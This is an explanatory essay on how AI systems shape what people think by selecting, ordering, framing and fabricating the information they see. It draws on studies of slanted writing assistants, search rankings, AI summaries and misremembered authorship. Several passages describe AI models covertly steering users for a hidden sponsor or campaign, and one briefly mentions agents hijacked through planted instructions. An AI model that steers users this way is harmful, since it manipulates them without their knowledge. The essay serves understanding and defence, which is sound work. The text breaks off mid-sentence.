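# How AI systems can shape the inputs from which people form ideas they take to be their own

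## What it means to shape the inputs of thought

An AI system can influence what a person thinks by presenting an argument. It can also shape the inputs to their thinking: the facts that reach them, the order and wording of those facts, and the ideas that appear on screen while they are still working out what to say. This second kind of influence is harder to see because the person does the reasoning and may feel that the conclusion is their own. Psychology, computer science and philosophy are all needed to work out how far it can steer the ideas that people take to be their own, or to be new.

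One writer's experience is a small example of the problem. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked people to write a short opinion on how social media affects society, then interviewed them while replaying the session. Whenever a writer stopped typing for a second or two, an AI writing assistant suggested how the text might continue. The researchers had instructed the assistant to lean one way, and told the writers so only afterwards. One participant, P15, had planned to write "more on the positives", but the suggestions were about fake news, mental health and harassment. P15 accepted some of them because they "weren't wrong", and reworded them because copying felt improper. Another participant, P2, saw that the text had drifted from a neutral starting point and was content with that, since P2 could always have changed it back.

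P2 was right about that, but the writers had only partial control. They could accept or refuse each suggestion but, as Bhat and colleagues observe, could not choose which ideas they saw.

Recommender systems, which come up often in this field, select and order items for each user, such as the posts in a feed, the next video or the products on a shopping page. They usually predict how likely the user is to click, watch or reply, based on what that user and similar users did before, and place the items with the highest predictions at the top.

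Chatbots and writing assistants run on language models, which are AI systems that produce text. Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict which words come next, then train it further to follow instructions. The operator of a chatbot or assistant can place hidden instructions before the user's words.

### Three ways to move the same writer

Suppose that a campaign for tighter regulation wants P15 to think worse of social media. It could try open persuasion, which means sending someone a message they can recognise as an attempt to change their mind. The campaign opens a chat window under its own name, says what it wants and makes its case. P15 knows who is behind the message and why, and can ask for a source or close the window. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons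 that they can inspect and reject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, likewise make transparent goals part of what they call rational persuasion. A campaign that is open about its aim can still lie about the facts.

Hidden persuasion means giving arguments to someone who does not know that the source aims to change their view. P15 goes to an ordinary chatbot for help with the essay, and the chatbot, on instructions from the campaign, brings up evidence against social media whenever the conversation allows. Its arguments could match those of the open campaign word for word, but P15 does not know that the source has an aim. P15 could know that the source is a machine and still not know this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) point out that a label saying "AI" identifies the source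 of a message but not the intent behind it.

Context shaping means changing what a person encounters, or its order or framing, so that they reach a thought by their own reasoning. For example, mentioning bullying more often than old friends can lead someone to conclude that social media does harm, without anyone arguing for that view. P15 remembers a case of bullying, judges it serious and writes it down. Every item P15 saw may be true, and P15 may have judged each one well.

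These categories overlap. A suggestion such as "social media makes teenagers lonely" contains a claim, so a strict reader could class P15's assistant as hidden persuasion. It is classed here as context shaping because much of the suggestions' effect came from prompting writers to think of ideas. Participant P16 said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without them, and several writers added their own experiences and examples. Many real systems will combine context shaping with hidden persuasion.

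A firmer difference is that hidden persuasion requires someone with an aim the other person does not know about, whereas context shaping can happen without any aim. If an assistant had suggested the same gloomy topics merely because gloomy essays were common in its training text, P15 would have seen the same ideas at the same moments and might well have written the same essay.

Nudging is an older practice related to context shaping. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as altering the "choice architecture", the arrangement of options in front of a person. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a typical example. Such a nudge aims to change what people choose, whereas context shaping affects what they come to think. Whether either counts as manipulation is a separate question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation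 from legitimate influence.

### Selecting, ordering, framing and fabricating

Four operations on a person's inputs cover most of what AI systems can do in this line.

Selection determines which items reach a person. An essay on social media could discuss loneliness, news, bullying, small businesses, family contact and much else, but a short one has room for only a few of these. Selection is hard for that person to notice, because nothing shows that an item was left out.

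Ordering keeps every item but changes the sequence. Few people scroll to the end of a feed, and a writer who has found three good points tends to stop looking, so ordering is partly a way of selecting. Timing is part of ordering too, because an idea that arrives before the writer's own has an advantage over it. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said the assistant came up with something in one second, faster than the writer could have.

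Framing changes the words, comparison or angle used to present a fact, but not the fact itself. For example, suppose a grandmother follows her grandchildren's lives through their photographs. One sentence might present this as closeness across a distance, and another as a substitute for visits. Neither is false, but they would lead an essay in opposite directions.

Fabricating adds material that has no basis, such as an invented statistic or a comment from a person who does not exist. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) mentions threat reports on covert campaigns that used language models to generate comments and fake personas, including campaigns that failed to gain traction. A fact-checker can catch fabrication because it relies on false material. Selecting, ordering and framing can all work with only true statements, so checking each fact in a list won't reveal that the list is lopsided.

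A recommender system mostly selects and orders what other people have made. A language model can perform all four operations within one sentence, since it picks the topic, puts it first, chooses the wording and may get the facts wrong. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) sums up this range of roles by describing AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information.

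A platform is the obvious candidate to carry out these operations, because it controls the ranking and the default settings. An advertiser can pay for a place in what the platform displays or in what a chatbot recommends. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examines language models that recommend sponsored products to shoppers and, in one version, are told to conceal their persuasive intent. A state can run accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, pressure a platform to make a subject hard to find, or publish large amounts of text in the hope that AI systems will use it.

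AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, allow more parties to shape the inputs from which people form ideas. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists people who use their agents against others, agents that steer their own users, and attackers who hijack someone else's agent, for example by planting instructions in text it will read. It also lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers, who affect an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. These parties need not be hostile. For example, a shopping agent whose maker earns a commission from one retailer may bring up that retailer more often.

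An AI system can shape these inputs without anyone intending it to. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks is not designed to promote any opinion, but if alarming posts attract more clicks, users will see more of them and may eventually conclude that things are getting worse. Similarly, Bhat and colleagues note that even a writing assistant without an overt political slant must select which framings, examples or arguments to present.

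### New to the person and new to the world

The idea of misinformation was new to P16 during that writing session, though it was already familiar to nearly everybody else. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who comes up with it, however many others had it before. A P-creative idea is also historically creative (H-creative) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. The plainer terms "new to the person" and "new to the world" describe novelty without addressing value.

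Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is just as imaginative even though Shakespeare wrote it first. But Boden says we might hesitate to call the girl creative if an adult had talked around the topic with her, encouraged figures of speech, and slipped one or more of the key ideas into the conversation.

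That adult is shaping context. The girl's sentence is the same either way, and she may be unable to tell which of the two histories produced it.

Boden's account of creativity suggests why shaping the inputs of thought could influence the ideas people form. One of the three kinds of creativity she describes is combinational, in which a person joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Someone who decides which familiar ideas appear together therefore partly determines which combinations are easy to make, though the thinker still does the combining.

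A person can be wrong about having thought of an idea unaided and, separately, about being the first to think of it. Feeds, writing assistants and everyday chatbot answers mainly supply ideas that are new to the person but that many others have already had, and the person may lose track of where they came from. A chatbot that tells a user their theory is a breakthrough affects the belief that an idea is new to the world. That belief is about the historical record, so introspection cannot settle it. Fake crowds and fake trends can affect either belief, for instance by making an old idea look new, or by repeating a slogan until readers think they spotted the pattern themselves.

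Machines also produce ideas that are new to the world. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) cites a program from the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip won a patent. A person who picks up such an idea from an AI system and later forgets where it came from will mistake it for their own, even though they are right that it is new.

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes AI's influence as "ecological" in that it can widen the range of ideas available to one professional while narrowing the range across all professionals. If many people draw on the same suggestions, more of them will have thoughts that are new to them, though fewer of those thoughts may be original.

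### Recognising an attempt

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn about marketers' goals and tactics. They use that knowledge when somebody tries to persuade them, so they do not simply absorb what others want them to believe.

In the model, an agent tries to persuade a target, who responds. According to the summary by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems in *The Washing Knowledge Model*, the target draws on knowledge of the topic, the agent (including the agent's motives and expertise) and persuasion itself. The agent draws on knowledge of the topic, the target and persuasion. Friestad and Wright call the target's response coping, which need not be hostile. A shopper can understand exactly how a salesman is trying to persuade them and still decide that the car is good.

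Resistance to persuasion starts with recognition, because detecting a tactic changes what the message means. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, give the example that many people know advertisers use puppies to stir the emotions. A viewer who thinks of this during a commercial sees the puppy as a tactic, and may argue with the claim, discount the source or resent the trick. Stories provoke less counter-argument, according to Fransen and colleagues, because their persuasive purpose is less clear. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* explains that brand placement, where a product appears inside a television programme, goes further and masks the attempt to persuade, so viewers may never use what they know about persuasion.

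P15 would be wary of the open campaign because it is plainly an attempt to persuade. The covert chatbot's motive is hidden, though a long run of one-sided arguments might reveal it. With context shaping, there may be no message to suspect. P15 would have to notice a pattern across many separate suggestions, or notice what was missing from them, while composing a sentence. Nielsen and colleagues cite later work suggesting that customers are less likely to use what they know about persuasion when motives are hidden and the situation is mentally demanding, and both conditions hold here. People may therefore not resist influence that they would resist if they recognized it as an attempt to persuade them.

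The model supports no claim stronger than "may". In its original form, it requires that people recognize the intent, so it explains little about people who notice nothing. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, extend it to them. According to Nielsen and colleagues' summary of their account, people can respond to a concealed attempt without consciously spotting it, through implicit associations or broad beliefs about how the media work. Someone who distrusts every feed has some protection of this kind, but also distrusts the good ones.

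Noticing an assistant's bias does not undo all of its influence either. Participant P5 noticed that the assistant's suggestions were skewed in favour of social media, was annoyed, and set about contradicting them, but the assistant had still raised the points that P5 was answering.

The model also describes resistance to influence but doesn't specify how strong the influence is. A frank argument that meets considerable resistance can still change a person's views more than a passing suggestion that meets none.

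## Choosing and framing true information

How far a choice of facts can move someone is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take the claim that social media does more harm than good, and suppose that twenty true facts bear on it, ten for and ten against. Suppose also that the facts are independent and equally strong, so that each one in favour multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5 and each one against divides them by 1.5. After *f* facts for the claim and *a* facts against it, a reader should hold:

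odds = starting odds × 1.5^(*f* − *a*)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. A reader who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and sees three facts on each side stays at 50%. A reader who starts at the same point but sees five facts for and one against reaches odds of about 5.06 to 1, or about 84%. Each has drawn the right conclusion from the six true facts they read. Seeing all ten supporting facts and no others would take a reader to about 98%, and seeing all twenty facts would return that reader to 50%.

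The only mistake made by the reader who reached 84% was treating the six facts as a fair sample. If an editor would have picked five favourable facts and one unfavourable fact whatever the truth was, the split reflects the editor's habits and is not evidence about social media. Of the fourteen omitted facts, nine count against the claim and five support it, so including them would exactly cancel the shift. A reader who knows the editor's rule can correct for it without knowing the omitted facts.

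A feed that ranks posts or an assistant that suggests topics can choose what people see, as an editor does. Someone who plants web pages for AI systems to find can change which facts those systems have to choose from.

### A judge who knows the design

Discounting does not remove all of a selector's power. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out believing that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge updates beliefs by the rules of probability and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but must by law report the full results.

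The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation, and would convict only the 30% who are guilty after a perfect one. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant then has exactly a one-half probability of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

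This is possible because the rules of probability require only that the judge's later beliefs average out to the starting belief. A belief of one half in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40% averages out to 0.3. The prosecutor can choose whichever spread of beliefs with that average helps most. On a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt, the payoff is zero below 0.5 and one from there upwards. A straight line from the origin to the top of that step has a height of 0.6 at the starting belief of 0.3, and 0.6 is the best conviction rate the prosecutor can get. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that the sender's best payoff is the height, at the starting belief, of the lowest concave curve that never dips below the payoff graph. The sender gains from persuasion whenever that curve is above the graph at the starting belief.

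The editor can read all twenty facts and then leave out fourteen, whereas the prosecutor can only decide what to look for. An AI research assistant is similarly limited if it chooses which searches to run but reports everything it finds. The prosecutor can get more convictions but can't change the judge's average belief in guilt, which stays at 30%. An editor can raise an audience's average belief only if readers fail to allow for what was left out.

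### When missing information does not come to mind

Many people do fail to discount, even when conditions make it easy. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested for selection neglect, which means treating the information one sees as a fair sample. In each task, a computer at a University of Bonn laboratory drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side as the guess, added others if there were fewer than three, and withheld the rest. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. In place of each withheld number, a control group saw the average of the possible values on its side of 100, either 70 or 130.

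In one task, participants saw 150 twice and 110 twice, which average 130. The computer had withheld two low numbers, worth 70 each on average, so the best estimate was 110. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 among people who had to allow for the missing numbers themselves. Across all eight tasks, the missing numbers shifted estimates roughly halfway from the correct answer to the plain average of the visible numbers.

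That half mostly reflects a mix of two kinds of people. Among participants whose answers followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them altogether. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce the neglect. More complicated sums increased it, even where the missing numbers were no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut it by about half. Enke infers that for many people the missing information never comes to mind.

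The task was artificial, but most of its artificial features should have helped participants account for the selection. They knew the selection rule, had money at stake and had no political loyalties to protect, whereas news readers seldom know the rule. But a reader who knows a subject well may notice that a familiar fact is missing, which nobody could do with random numbers. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others.

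### Choosing the subject

A selector can also affect which issues people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. Communication researchers call this agenda setting, a term Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced in a 1972 article on the 1968 US presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the campaign, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue received in the news media those voters used. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation cannot show whether the coverage influenced voters, since editors may have been responding to the public's concerns.

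For the experiments in *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder edited recordings of television newscasts so that some viewers saw extra stories about one national problem, such as weak defences or pollution. After several days, those viewers ranked that problem higher among the country's troubles. They also gave it more weight when they judged the president's performance, an effect known as priming. A newscast could therefore change what viewers thought of a president by changing which issues they judged him on.

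*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) applies agenda setting to machines. Before elections in the European Union and the United States, its researchers had bots send neutral queries to four search engines and also questioned language models. Some of the queries asked for the most important issues in the US election, and the researchers sorted the issues returned by whether they mattered more to Democratic or to Republican voters. They report evidence of political bias, drawn from several thousand pages of search results but only about 200 answers from language models. An audit like this measures only what the systems display, so it cannot show whether any voter's priorities changed.

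### The order of search results

Experiments on search rankings have measured their effect on readers. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five such experiments in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted them in testimony to the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. In the first, 102 people from the San Diego area read short biographies of the two candidates to be Australia's prime minister in 2010, whom they knew little or nothing about, and said which one they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real results, six to a page, but in different orders. For one group the web pages favouring Julia Gillard came first, for another those favouring Tony Abbott came first, and for a control group the ranking favoured neither. Afterwards, participants said again which candidate they would vote for.

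Three of the later experiments disguised the slant by moving one result for the other candidate up to the first page. The last tested undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, with three candidates.

| Experiment | People | Rise in the number of supporters of the promoted candidate | Gain in that candidate's share of the vote | Gave no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 22 points | 75% |
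| San Diego, opposing result placed fourth | 102 | 63.3% | 28 points | 85% |
| San Diego, opposing result placed third | 102 | 36.7% | 16 points | 100% |
| United States, online, opposing result placed third | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19 points | 91.4% |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 10.6% | about 3.5 points | 99.5% |

The percentage increase in a candidate's supporters is easy to confuse with the percentage-point gain in vote share. In the US online experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people who saw slanted rankings supported the promoted candidate before searching, and 961 did so afterwards. That is 37.1% more supporters but a gain of only 19 percentage points in vote share. In India, each voter saw a ranking, chosen at random, that promoted one of three candidates. About a third of voters would therefore have supported the promoted candidate at the outset, so a 10.6% increase in supporters is a gain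 of roughly 3.5 percentage points.

Epstein and Robertson say in their summary that slanted rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by "20% or more", and Epstein has spoken of 80% in some groups. The computer scientist Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, criticised how they derived and presented these figures. The 80% is the rise in supporters among moderate Republicans, one of many subgroups compared in the US online experiment. If half of such a group had supported the promoted candidate to begin with, an 80% rise would mean that a net 40 people in every 100 had changed sides. In India, the shift was only about 10% even on the researchers' own measure. They also give a figure of 19.8% for India after leaving out 56 people who moved against the ranking, but such an exclusion would raise the result of any experiment of this kind.

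Epstein and Robertson counted people as aware of the bias only if they said that something about the rankings had bothered them and then described a bias, so anyone who noticed the slant without minding it was counted as unaware. The people counted as aware showed no sign of being protected from its influence. In the US online experiment, the number of supporters rose by 45.0% among them and by 36.3% among everyone else. That difference is within the margin of error, and people who read more of the results may have been more likely to notice the slant and also more exposed to it.

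Epstein's group has repeated the result several times. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, report a rise of 39.0% in a new sample. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested questions other than elections on people who had no strong opinions about them. The number who took the promoted view rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% on fracking and by 17.8% on whether people are born gay. On artificial intelligence, the number rose from 124 to 155 of 246 people, or about 13 percentage points.

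Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, a study whose hypotheses and analysis plan they published before collecting data. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a page of ten search results on a debated topic, such as whether obesity is a disease. Every page had equal numbers of results for and against, and only how strongly their order favoured one side varied. Attitudes moved about as far with a strong slant as with a weak one, and a statistical comparison favoured "no effect of order" by more than eight to one.

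However, the larger the share of supporting pages among those people opened, the more their attitudes moved towards support (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who had read equally from both sides, which side the ranking put first made no difference. Similarly, in an experiment from *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), a slanted ranking predicted a change of opinion only when people opened at least one article.

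The study by Draws and colleagues doesn't cleanly refute Epstein's, because its main measure was the size of each person's change regardless of direction. A ranking that pushed some people up and others down by the same amount would not register. In an unplanned analysis of direction, among people with the most slanted rankings, those who saw the supporting results first moved up by 0.50 on a seven-point scale, and those who saw the opposing results first moved down by 0.17.

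Both sets of results make sense if ranking works mainly by affecting what people read. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks in which 91.5% fell on the first page of results. In their US online experiment, people spent about five minutes on average with 30 results, and at least five of the six on the first page leaned the same way. For most of these people, the ranking had much the same effect as leaving results out. Draws and colleagues put both sides on one page and required participants to spend at least two minutes on it, so they could easily find the other side.

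Nearly all of these experiments involved people with weak opinions, a single session and no competing source. The Indian voters, who already knew the candidates and were in the middle of a campaign, changed their views far less than the Americans who were asked about an election in Australia. Some of that difference may have other causes, but it is a reason not to apply the larger figures to real elections.

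### From a list of results to a written answer

A search engine that writes an answer above its results chooses the sources and the wording for the user. An early form of this is the featured snippet, a boxed extract from one web page. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that users tended to adopt the snippet's stance on topics such as school uniforms, and to use its reasoning in their own arguments for it.

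*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested AI summaries that researchers had slanted to stress either benefits or harms on four debated topics. Compared with seeing no summary, reading one shifted people's attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its stance. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position made no difference to intentions or policy support.

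Somebody had chosen the slant in that experiment. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system would change people's opinions when nobody had chosen a slant. They had 1,912 Americans read accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Each person read either Wikipedia's accounts or one of three versions by GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data to produce a liberal and a conservative framing. All the versions were factually accurate.

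Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The averages were 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default version, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one. Relative to Wikipedia, the default version moved opinion a tenth of a point (0.14 standard deviations) toward the liberal end, as if one reader in ten had moved one step along the scale.

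This result is less certain than the one for the liberal framing. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative.

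Because readers were assigned texts at random, the comparison with Wikipedia can show that the choice of text caused the difference in opinion, but not which feature of the text was responsible. The two accounts may differ in clarity, vividness and the facts they include, as well as in political slant. An earlier study, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from Wikipedia articles. A more memorable account of a strike might win more sympathy for the strikers without being more slanted.

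Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either. The results would look the same if GPT-4o were even-handed and Wikipedia leaned slightly to the right. The comparison also left out people who read nothing, so it can't show how much either text changed its readers' views.

Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids much of this trouble, because the same model wrote both. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, three times the gap between readers of the default version and readers of Wikipedia. This is better evidence that framing can move opinion while the facts stay accurate, though the researchers had asked the model for these framings. Readers of the default version ended up closer to readers of the liberal version than to readers of the conservative one. In supplementary analyses, GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, even when it wasn't told to act as a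 historian.

According to a press release on the study, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the effects are modest but could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. Shu and colleagues measured opinions right after a single session, so their experiment does not test whether the effects compound. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper, reports larger shifts after repeated exposure to content with the same slant. Whether that applies to ordinary chatbot use depends partly on whether the slant of a chatbot's answers stays the same across subjects.

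*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares each news summary with the article it summarises, which shows what the AI system changed more directly than a comparison with a separate account of the same event could. The summaries were on the whole accurate and less partisan than the articles, but the direction of the remaining shifts varied by topic. Among neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% got a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. On guns, the summaries shifted 36% of left-leaning articles to neutral but only 28% of right-leaning ones, a net movement to the right. Someone who reads about both subjects through such a browser would be pushed slightly to the left on gender and diversity and slightly to the right on guns.

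## Why a supplied idea can feel like one's own

The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed could often say which ideas had come from the assistant because they were watching a replay of the session. Most people have no replay, so when they look back on an idea a week later, they have to work out where it came from and can get it wrong.

Psychologists use the term source monitoring for the process by which people judge where a memory or idea came from. In the standard account, set out in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), people infer an idea's origin from what the memory is like, rather than reading it off a stored label. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) lists the clues they use as sensory detail, time and place, the feelings attached to the memory, and traces of the mental work behind it. Someone who remembers a colleague's voice will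 credit the colleague, while someone who remembers two false starts before the idea came will consider it their own. If these traces are faint, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. Encyclopedia.com's entry on source monitoring mentions the familiar mistake of telling a joke to the person one heard it from.

Text from a writing assistant offers few of these clues. It has no voice or face, it deals with the subject the user is already thinking about, and it appears in the user's document, where the user edits it. It also reads smoothly, and Zindulka and colleagues cite evidence that people mistake ease of reading for a sign that they produced the words themselves.

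### Taking another person's idea for one's own

Cryptomnesia, also called unconscious plagiarism, means mistaking an idea encountered elsewhere for a new idea of one's own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the standard experiment in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming items in categories such as sports, musical instruments and four-legged animals. Each student then tried to write down only the items they had named themselves, and afterwards to add items nobody had mentioned.

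In a passage that The Marginalian (2014) reprints, the psychologist Ronald Kellogg reports that 75% of the students listed at least one of somebody else's items as their own, and 70% offered at least one old item as new. Hot Air's *The accidental plagiarist in all of us* (2016) puts plagiarised answers at only 7% to 9% of all answers, which is one or two in a list of sixteen. Some of these may have been guesses, since the students had to fill a fixed number of spaces.

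*Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) reports that people made errors even when they could leave spaces blank. In one experiment, 19 people who had named items with a partner later sorted everything they could recall into "own" and "partner's". They claimed 9.4% of the partner's items that they recalled after a day and 22.1% after a week. They also credited the partner with 6.3% of their own items after a day and 17.2% after a week. The difference between the two kinds of error could have been due to chance. People seem to lose track of where items came from in general, without a particular tendency to favour themselves.

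The partner can also be a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (Marsh and Bower, 1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in puzzles, and they plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini, 1999), the rate of plagiarism also depended on distraction and on how similar the sources were, as expected if people infer an idea's origin from clues.

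What people do with an idea after meeting it matters more. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked groups of four students to think of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. The students then wrote down three improvements to each idea in one set, imagined the ideas in another, and did not see the rest again. A week later they tried to recall their own ideas. They claimed as their own about 1.4 of every twelve ideas that other students had proposed and they had improved, compared with 0.5 of every twelve they had imagined and 0.3 of every twelve they had not seen again. The corresponding figures in a second experiment, on ways to improve student life, were 1.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The two experiments had only 27 and 29 participants, but the result matches a series of earlier ones by the same researchers, in which improving an idea twice raised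 the rate of such claims as much as thirteenfold. Offering money for accuracy did not remove the effect.

Perfect and Stark also tested why this happens. Each student improved some ideas for their own use and others for an older person's use. They later claimed both kinds as their own about equally often, so personal relevance does not seem to be the cause. In earlier work, imagining an idea that somebody else had already improved did not make people more likely to claim it, which rules out richness of detail as the cause. The remaining explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, and the person later remembers doing that work and concludes that the idea was theirs.

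This resembles what P15 did when rewording the assistant's suggestions. Reactive writing, in which a writer starts by judging an AI's suggestions instead of with their own ideas, involves a lot of this rewording. A conscientious writer who rewords every suggestion may therefore be more likely to misremember whose idea it was.

Improving an idea did not make the students more likely to offer it as new when they were asked for fresh ideas. In a study that Perfect and Stark describe, people more often repeated a partner's ideas as new if the partner had posed as an expert, but the partner's supposed expertise did not affect which ideas they remembered as their own.

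### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues ran the closest equivalent with a modern AI system. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas on each problem, with each idea written as one to three keywords. The participants then expanded every idea into a sentence. They worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and for the rest they had to paste in text from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the underlying idea alone or with AI support.

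| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source named correctly | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| With the chatbot | Participant alone | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Participant alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 |

Participants who had expanded a chatbot's idea in their own words claimed 62% of those ideas as theirs. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been wrong only half the time. Participants were also fairly confident in their answers, and slightly more so when they were wrong.

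A score below 50% means that something misled participants, most likely the sentence they saw during the test. They weren't shown the original keywords, so they could have reasoned that an idea in their own words must be their own. The same reasoning would lead them to credit the chatbot with their own ideas when it had written the sentence, which they did 36% of the time. It would also produce correct answers when one source had supplied both the idea and the sentence, so the 79.3% in the last row probably overstates how much they remembered. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people remembered an idea's source in 39% of the cases where they recognised the solution.

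Participants also misremembered the work itself. On topics they had worked on, they claimed to remember 39% of the solutions that the researchers had invented for the test, such as genetically modified kelp that attracts plastic.

The 62% may overstate the rate of stolen ideas. A participant could have typed an idea into the chatbot and pasted back a tidier version, in which case "on my own" would be partly true. Many of the ideas were also commonplace, such as "Promote eco-friendly materials", which plenty of participants must have met before the experiment. Nobody worked with a human partner, so the results don't show that people confuse their own ideas with a chatbot's more often than with a colleague's. They do show that, broadly as Perfect and Stark found, people are especially bad at remembering where an idea came from when someone or something else supplied it and they then developed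 it themselves.

A person may also know that an AI system wrote something and not say so. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 people, in which users did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text but still did not publicly name the AI as its author. The name on an essay is therefore poor evidence of what the writer remembers or believes about its origin. Users felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, which fits the idea that people judge authorship partly by the work they put in.

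### The feeling of discovery

People often recognise a new idea of their own by the feeling that comes with it. An "Aha" moment brings surprise, pleasure and sudden certainty. It is a reasonable guide, since solutions that come with one are right more often than those that don't. But the same feeling can be induced for a wrong answer, which is called a false insight.

In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022), 150 students studied lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". After each list they solved four anagrams, one of which the researchers had arranged to look like a word it didn't spell. For example, the letters of ENDANGER were arranged to look like GARDENER. Students pressed a key when they had a solution, which made the anagram vanish, then typed their answer and reported whether it had come with an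 "Aha".

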